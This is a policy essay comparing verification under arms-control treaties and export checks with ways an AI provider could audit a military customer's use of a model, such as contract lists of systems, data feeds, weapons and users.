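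On a classified network, a provider could ask for something like Golden Sentry's yearly count. The contract would require the integrator to list every system that uses the model and to let staff with security clearances compare the list with what is installed. An inspector could then discover, without reading any prompts, that a drone-defense model had also become part of a strike planner. The inspector would be checking where the model is installed rather than how it is used, and end-use checks are fairly good at establishing location. The count would not reveal a change of purpose within one system, and it would work only while the customer kept the model on systems that the inspectors could visit.

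The contract could also include an equivalent of the unverified rating used in export-control checks. If the customer refused an inspection or could not produce the agreed records within 60 days, the provider could withhold the next version of the model without having to prove a breach. The installed version would keep working, but the risk of losing the next one would give the customer a reason to comply.

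The provider would have to be careful about whom it sent to check on a customer. Some of the people who made end-use checks for the Commerce Department also had the job of promoting American exports, and GAO, in an audit of firearms exports, told the department to address these potentially conflicting duties. Engineers whose job is to help a military customer use a model would have the same conflict if they also checked how the customer used it.

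All these checks require the buyer's consent, even when a government conducts them. Commerce officials arrange their visits in advance with the foreign government or company, and China could delay them for years. Buyers usually agree because they want American goods and the US government can block further sales. An AI company inspecting the Pentagon would be checking its own government, which controls inspectors' clearances and access to buildings and can turn to other suppliers.

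## Biological and chemical weapons treaties: the exception for protective research

Two treaties each ban a whole class of weapons but let governments work with the same materials for protection. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on each government's stated purpose and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes a similar exception but limits quantities and sites, and inspectors check those limits.

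### What the two treaties allow

A country that wants to test an anthrax vaccine needs anthrax bacteria. Article I of the biological treaty therefore bans only agents and toxins whose type or quantity has no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease.) The article's second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no exception for protection.

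The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 member states (UNODA, *About the Biological Weapons Convention*). It sets no numerical limit on how much of a biological agent a state may hold, so an inspector could measure a stock but would have no figure to compare it with. Such a limit would mean little for bacteria, because a gram can grow into kilograms within days. The treaty also does not define defensive research (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*).

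The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for several purposes, including protection. The text reproduced by India's National Authority for the convention defines protective purposes as those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals" and against chemical weapons. For example, an army may make a small amount of sarin, a nerve agent, to test its gas masks.

### The Soviet program behind civilian institutes

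Soon after signing the biological treaty in 1972, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Some of its institutes did real medical work, and its scientists also prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for war. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people. According to the New York Review of Books, the Soviet Union expanded the program after the treaty made it illegal.

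In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed about the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet germ weapons program mainly from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. British and American officials visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 under a special arrangement. They saw equipment that suggested weapons work, but their hosts maintained that the research was defensive, which is also how Iraq described its germ weapons program.

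Routine inspections would have made the Soviet program harder to hide, though they might not have stopped a government that was willing to lie about 66 deaths. Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had ten 20,000-liter fermenters. Antibiotic makers also use very large fermenters, so size alone would not have proved that the plant made weapons, but an inspector could have asked for production records and taken samples.

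### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In September 2001, Miller and her colleagues revealed three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA tried to buy a Soviet bomblet that sprays germs as a fine mist. When the CIA couldn't get one, it had a copy built and tested at Battelle, a military contractor. In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, to see how easily a terrorist could do the same and whether the plant would give off detectable signs. Both projects used harmless substitutes for weapons germs. In Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had made resistant to Russia's vaccine, and to test the American vaccine against it.

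The government argued that all three were defensive and therefore lawful. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the bomblets, and the CIA's copy had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the treaty allows small quantities of an agent for studying how to protect people against it (International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001)). A White House lawyer led a review by several departments, which cleared Clear Vision while the project was under way.

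A State Department official replied that the treaty bans even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" (Brugger, 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* makes the most detailed legal criticism. He argues that the word "designed" in the second paragraph refers to how an object is engineered, whatever its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, Clear Vision probably broke the treaty even though the CIA wanted only to study a threat. Enemark considers Bacchus questionable because the factory was equipment for making germs for weapons, even if it never held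 any such germs. He is more favorable to Jefferson, which involved a known strain and was to produce a gram or less.

Enemark cites James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, for the view that the treaty was never meant to allow delivery devices for defense. But when Miller and her colleagues described the projects to him, Leonard called them "foolish, but not illegal" and said that such work should be done openly. The two views are compatible if he thought a bomblet without a fuse was not yet a delivery device.

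Enemark's reading fits the wording of the second paragraph better, though the missing fuse is the government's best answer to it. The defense of Jefferson has merit, but it would also let any country copy any dangerous germ that another country had already made. In each case, the government's own lawyers decided whether its purpose was defensive. They did not review all the projects together, because the Pentagon never reported the Nevada factory to the White House.

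Some Clinton administration officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same three projects. In 2004, according to Enemark, the deputy director of a new American biodefense center summarized its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", a list that would also describe a weapons program. The next year, the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive program, in a report that cited published Chinese research on germs in aerosols.

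Weeks before the disclosures, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have required members to declare certain biodefense sites, probably including Battelle's laboratory, and open them to inspection. Officials told Miller and her colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied any connection and said that inspections would hamper biodefense and expose business secrets. Both concerns are valid, but without inspections, other governments had to rely on American assurances, which were similar to those Moscow had given the United States.

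### How the chemical treaty counts

The chemical treaty also bans weapons by purpose, but its annexes express much of that ban as numerical limits. They sort the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains sarin, mustard gas and other substances with little or no peaceful use. A member may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never hold more than one tonne in total, according to the text in the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000* (2000). The rules also limit where a country can make them.

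| Where a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals | Most it may make in a year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility, with no batch reactor larger than 100 liters | 1 tonne, counting everything the country acquires | Yes |
| One other facility for protective purposes | 10 kilograms | Yes |
| Other approved facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kilograms each | Yes |
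| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 grams each | No |

If inspectors find that a laboratory for testing gas masks made 15 kilograms of sarin last year, the country has broken the treaty, and nobody has to establish what the sarin was for. If the laboratory made five kilograms, inspectors can still ask whether testing masks requires that much, because the treaty also limits the amount to what the purpose justifies. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry uses in larger amounts, and plants must declare them above set thresholds.

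The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. No comparable international body could check what became of the Soviet germ weapons.

### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped remove and destroy them. But inspectors found traces of nerve agents at a site where Syria had declared none, and Syria kept changing its explanation. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government.

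The inspectors could show that Syria's declaration was incomplete by comparing it with their samples. Nobody could have checked a promise to work only on defense in this way. But the inspectors could not make Syria give up what it had hidden. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end the joint investigation. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A new government offered to help the OPCW search for the rest, but only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

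Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which isn't on any of the schedules because the world uses so much of it to treat water and make plastics. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, but inspectors who count scheduled chemicals would not notice a few cylinders going to an air base.

Novichok is a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not on the schedules, and an assassin needs far less than the 100 grams at which laboratories must make declarations.

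Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list. The poisoning still broke the treaty, because the general ban covers every toxic chemical used as a weapon, including those missing from the schedules that guide inspections.

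### Review before the experiment

American policy requires review of dangerous biological research before the work begins. On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ more harmful in one of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily, making it resist treatment or weakening a vaccine's effect against it. The ban applies if the research seeks such an outcome or has a substantial risk of producing it, and the result could seriously harm society. A scientist who wants only to improve a vaccine may therefore still lose funding. Project Jefferson would have needed close review under this rule because it set out to make anthrax bacteria that a vaccine might not stop.

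Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls under the definition. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the work might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body reviews it and recommends whether the agency should fund it. If the risk increases later, the scientist must stop the work and report the increase. The report is due within 24 hours if the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

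The review body may also audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. If it audited that many at random, a scientist who filed three false statements would have a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of at least one audit, far higher than an exporter's chance of an end-use check. But an auditor who reads only the proposal will not learn what the laboratory did.

The policy replaces lists with case-by-case judgments of risk, whereas the chemical treaty relies on lists to make its ban checkable. Case-by-case judgment can catch dangerous experiments that aren't on any list, but it leaves scientists unsure what the rule covers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favors stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed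 Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the broad categories could impede work on infectious diseases.

The policy also does not ban purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, and it cannot stop privately funded work. The policy has barely started to operate. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects paused until NIH issues its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page for researchers, still listed those requirements as pending in mid-November.

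An AI provider could follow these steps in the same order. Its contract could require an integrator to describe each new system before connecting the model to it, and to stop and report if the system's use changed. The provider would then review a drone-defense product before it became a strike planner, when both companies would lose less from a refusal.

### Would numbers have saved the biological treaty?

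Comparing the two treaties suggests that a rule about purpose is easier to enforce when it refers to quantities, places and declared activities. The comparison is not a clean test, because the chemical treaty also has a permanent staff of inspectors, and numbers would achieve little if nobody checked them. In the 1980s, members of the biological treaty agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, and they later added their biodefense programs. From 1987 to 1995, only 70 of 139 members sent in any information, and only 11 did so every year.

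Chemical weapons are also easier to count than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of sarin to use it in battle, and that takes large plants and storage sites, while a biological weapons program can start with a vial of bacteria. AI models are more like bacteria, because a customer can copy a model's files and one request may be enough to choose a target. A cap on the number of requests would be a poor equivalent of the one-tonne limit. The treaty's rules about places and declared facilities would apply better to AI.

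### What a military AI contract could count

Suppose a provider sells a model to a contractor that guards an air base against drones. The contract could name the systems that run the model, the people who may use them, the data they receive, and the weapons they can send instructions to. Someone with access to the base's network could check all four without asking why anyone made a request.

| What the contract lists | Example of a permitted entry | What an inspector would check | What the check would miss |
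|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | The base's drone-defense software | Where the model is installed and which programs call it | A new function added inside the same software |
| Data sources | Radars and cameras around the base | Which feeds reach the model | Facts about other targets that a user types in |
| Connected weapons | Two jammers and a battery of interceptors | Which weapons accept the software's instructions | An officer who reads the answer and phones an artillery unit |
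| Users | The air-defense crew | Accounts and login records | A crew member who also works for the strike planners |

A list of systems is probably the easiest to check, but a contract that named only "Maven" would have allowed everything Maven later became. The contract would also have to name functions or versions, so that a major update required a new entry.

An inspector can learn more about a system's purpose from its data sources. A system can find a rocket launcher 40 kilometers away if it receives satellite pictures, but not if it receives only short-range radar tracks. But military software often merges data before passing it to the model, so the inspector would have to trace each feed back to its sensor. The permitted feeds might also include drone detectors that locate the drones' pilots.

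The list of connected weapons comes closest to separating protection from attack. For example, a jammer with a range of two kilometers cannot bomb a depot. Interceptor drones are harder to classify because some can also hit vehicles. The list would not restrict a model that only advises people, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic describe much of their military work.

A list of approved users works best when defense and attack are separate jobs, as they are for a bank's security team with vetted access to a cyber model. But in a small unit, the same officers may do both.

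The lists cover some of each other's gaps. To plan strikes with the drone-defense model, the military would have to enter the targets by hand, ask an air-defense operator to submit them, and pass on the answers by phone. That is too slow for a thousand targets a day but easy for one. Similarly, the chemical treaty can make a large stockpile hard to hide but can miss a few grams of Novichok.

The lists would also produce breaches that nobody objects to. For example, if drones attacked a second base, the crew there might need the model before anyone had amended the contract. The provider could allow emergency additions to the lists as long as the customer reported them within a few days.

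A provider should still keep the general rule against use in attacks alongside the lists. Without it, a customer could plan strikes in an unlisted way without breaching the contract. The chemical treaty has a general rule of this kind, so Navalny's poisoners broke the treaty even though the agent they used was not listed.
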